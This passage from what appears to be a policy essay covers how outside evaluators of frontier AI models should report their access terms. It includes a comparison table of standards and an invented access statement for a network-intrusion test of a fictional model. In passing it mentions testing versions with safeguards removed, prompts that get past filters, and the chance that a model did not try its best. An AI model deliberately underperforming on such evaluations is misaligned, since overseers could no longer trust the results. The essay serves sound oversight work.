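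Under the most useful term, SecureBio states in the public report if it thinks its access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model, and explains how this likely affected its assessment of the risk. In many reports, evaluators mention a short testing window without saying whether it mattered. Readers who aren't biologists depend on the evaluator, who usually knows, to tell them whether eight days was enough for a particular test.

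Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm, and tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so the system card isn't the only account of its findings.

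AEF-1 works only if evaluators are willing to accept its drawbacks. An evaluator that admits its access was inadequate gives the developer a less flattering statement to quote in the system card, and might not be invited back. If all serious evaluators followed the same rules, a developer could not turn to a more accommodating one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement for the same reason, to stop companies from seeking out friendly auditors.

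### Templates for reporting results

Other proposals deal mainly with what goes into a report. STREAM covers tests for chemical and biological risks in developers' model reports, and Charnock and colleagues see such work as a way to describe evaluations more fully without publishing dangerous details. Audit cards are another format for reporting evaluations. The US government published its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance is most useful for its advice on the test setup, which is to fit the harness and budget to the claim.

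Governments are trying to agree on shared practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first best-practice document in July, and UK AISI expects that agreement between the institutes will make their evaluations easier to compare. Canadian guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they can by default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

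Someone has to fill in the details in all of these documents. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists and forms take a lot of work, repeat what is already in system cards, and have not been widely adopted. Their Evaluation Cards therefore collect published results automatically. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and then built a website that shows, for each result, whether a reader has enough information to reproduce it, who reported it, how complete the documentation is, and whether other reports disagree. The site does not assign grades or enforce a standard.

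Of the results discussed in the last section, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6% and the randomness setting for 93.9%. No agent test result had both a recorded plan and recorded limits for the run. That gap is serious, given how much a larger token budget can raise an agent's score.

The benchmarks themselves appeared even less well documented, with the median benchmark filling the equivalent of three of the 28 fields that the website tracks. This low figure is partly due to gaps in the website's own coverage. Many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which the team had matched to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other 424, a field may be empty because nobody has yet extracted the information from a published paper.

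Automatic collection also can't find what nobody has published. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out decisions that leave no public trace, such as commitments made before a test. Software can often find a model's name and score on a web page, but not that the evaluator had eight days or that the developer's lawyers had a veto, unless somebody reported it.

The table compares these requirements. The last column covers only the few fields that Evaluation Cards treats as the minimum for repeating a test.

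| Access condition | EU code | Levels from Charnock and colleagues | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Evaluation Cards, minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Checkpoints and a version without refusal training from AL1 | Version close to release, plus a request for one without safeguards; the report names them | None |
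| Query settings and limits | Enough computing power for long runs and reruns | Choice of sampling method from AL2 | The report gives the harness, tools and settings | Randomness and answer length; for agents, also harness, plan and limits |
| Logging by the developer | No storage or analysis before launch without permission | None | None listed | None |
| Reasoning traces | As appropriate | From AL1 | None listed | None |
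| Internals and fine-tuning | As appropriate | Fine-tuning from AL2, activations and gradients from AL3 | Enough for the property under test | None |
| Company information | System prompt, relevant training data, past results | More at each level | System prompt, training, internal results and known weaknesses, where relevant | None |
| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example | At least 20 business days, more at AL3 | The report gives the dates and any effect on the conclusions | None |
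| Publication | After launch, a delay of at most 30 business days in most cases | None | Evaluator controls the text; developer can identify confidential business information | None |

None of these standards covers everything. The EU code comes closest on what access to grant, and AEF-1 comes closest on what to tell the public. An evaluator could reasonably request the access described in the EU code and report according to AEF-1, but would still have to add who kept the logs.

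### A sample access statement

An access statement can be short. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, asks an outside group to test whether its new model, Heron 3, can break into company networks. The group builds 20 simulated networks and makes 15 attempts on each. None succeeds. A press officer suggests the headline "Heron 3 cannot break into company networks". The group's report includes this statement:

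> We tested the 2 March checkpoint of Heron 3. Larkfield told us that the version it released on 30 March has the same weights, but we could not check this. Larkfield switched off its external filters for us but did not supply a version without refusal training, and the model refused every attempt on three of the 20 networks. We wrote the prompts, built the harness and chose the tools. Larkfield limited each attempt to 10 million tokens and fixed the reasoning effort at medium. We kept full transcripts and network logs. Larkfield agreed not to store our prompts or the model's answers, but we could not verify that it complied. We saw summaries of the model's reasoning but no raw traces, and we had no access to token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning. Larkfield stated that none of its own hacking tests, which we did not see, contradicted our results. We had access for eight working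 days, from 3 to 12 March, which was too short to adapt our harness to this model. Larkfield paid us a fixed fee. It could remove trade secrets from this report but could not block it, and it removed nothing.

With this information, the headline has to change to a claim that fits the evidence, such as "In eight working days, we did not get a March checkpoint of Heron 3 to break into any of 17 simulated networks, using up to 10 million tokens per attempt at medium reasoning effort. It refused to attack three others."

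The number fell from 20 to 17 because refusals don't measure ability. Seventeen is a small sample. If these networks were a random sample from a larger set, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the model being able to break into up to about 16% of that set within 15 attempts each. The 255 attempts on the 17 networks don't lower this figure much, because repeated attempts on one network provide little information about the others.

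The headline should state the token limit and the reasoning effort, because changing either might reverse the result. It should also name the checkpoint, since the only evidence linking it to the product is Larkfield's statement. Readers can then decide whether to trust Larkfield and apply the finding to the released model, or to limit it to the checkpoint.

Because the group had only summaries of the model's reasoning, it can't claim that the model tried its best. Larkfield's statement about its own tests may reassure some readers, but the group shouldn't present it as a second finding. The logging promise doesn't affect this year's result, but it will matter if Heron 4 does well on the same networks, because Larkfield might have trained that model on them.

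The terms of publication also affect how much weight the report deserves. Because Larkfield could not have blocked the report, readers know that this group could have reported a successful attack. But they don't know whether Larkfield hired other groups on different terms.

If a single attempt had succeeded, the headline would need far fewer qualifications. "A March checkpoint of Heron 3 broke into a simulated company network" would be valid despite the short window, the token limit and the missing traces, provided the group had confirmed from its logs that the break-in was genuine.

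A headline is too short to include the whole statement, so a workable rule is to include only those conditions that could overturn the claim if they changed in a realistic way. Developers who quote the result in a system card should also quote the conditions in the headline.

### When openness helps attackers

Evaluation reports could also help attackers if they describe the prompts that got past a filter or the steps a model helped a biologist with. UK AISI reports that evaluators discussed how openness about methods can conflict with limiting the spread of worrying capabilities, and that what to share remains an open question. They also discussed how flexible report templates should be, since evaluations vary so much.

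This is a good reason to withhold some methods and results, but it rarely applies to an access statement. A criminal reading the Heron 3 statement would learn that this group had not been able to try fine-tuning the model. A capable attacker would probably try fine-tuning anyway, and readers need to know that the group couldn't in order to interpret the result. Dates, token limits, funding and veto rights would hardly help attackers. The exceptions are details of the safeguards, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a message.

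Evaluators can also give different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Under the EU code, the AI Office similarly receives each company's report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Evaluators can set the criteria for withholding information in advance to stop people from using danger as an excuse to withhold it. SecureBio checks material against an existing list of biological content that models should refuse to provide, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments.

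### Who can check the statement

Readers of the Heron 3 report can't verify that the group had eight days or that Larkfield left its filters off. Usually only the developer and the evaluator know, and both may want the test to look thorough. Evaluation Cards can flag an empty field but can't check whether a completed one is accurate. Its information on evaluators' independence comes from how they describe themselves.

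The EU code lets a company either describe to the AI Office the access it gave outside evaluators or arrange for the evaluators to send that information themselves. If the AI Office received both accounts, they would be harder to falsify, because it could compare them and easily see any disagreement about the number of days or the version tested. Sending both would take little extra work, since the company and the evaluators already have the information.

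Computer records could confirm some of the other details reported about access. A server log can show when an account was active, how many tokens it used and whether the filters were on, although the developer usually controls that log. Cryptographic fingerprints of the weights could show whether the tested and released versions match. These records would not show whether an evaluator had softened its conclusions to keep a client.

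Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem by inspecting the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could read the contracts, interview both sides and compare a sample of access statements with the records. Very few people have the expertise to do this, and many of them work for evaluators or developers, so the inspectors would need conflict-of-interest rules as strict as those for the auditors they inspect.
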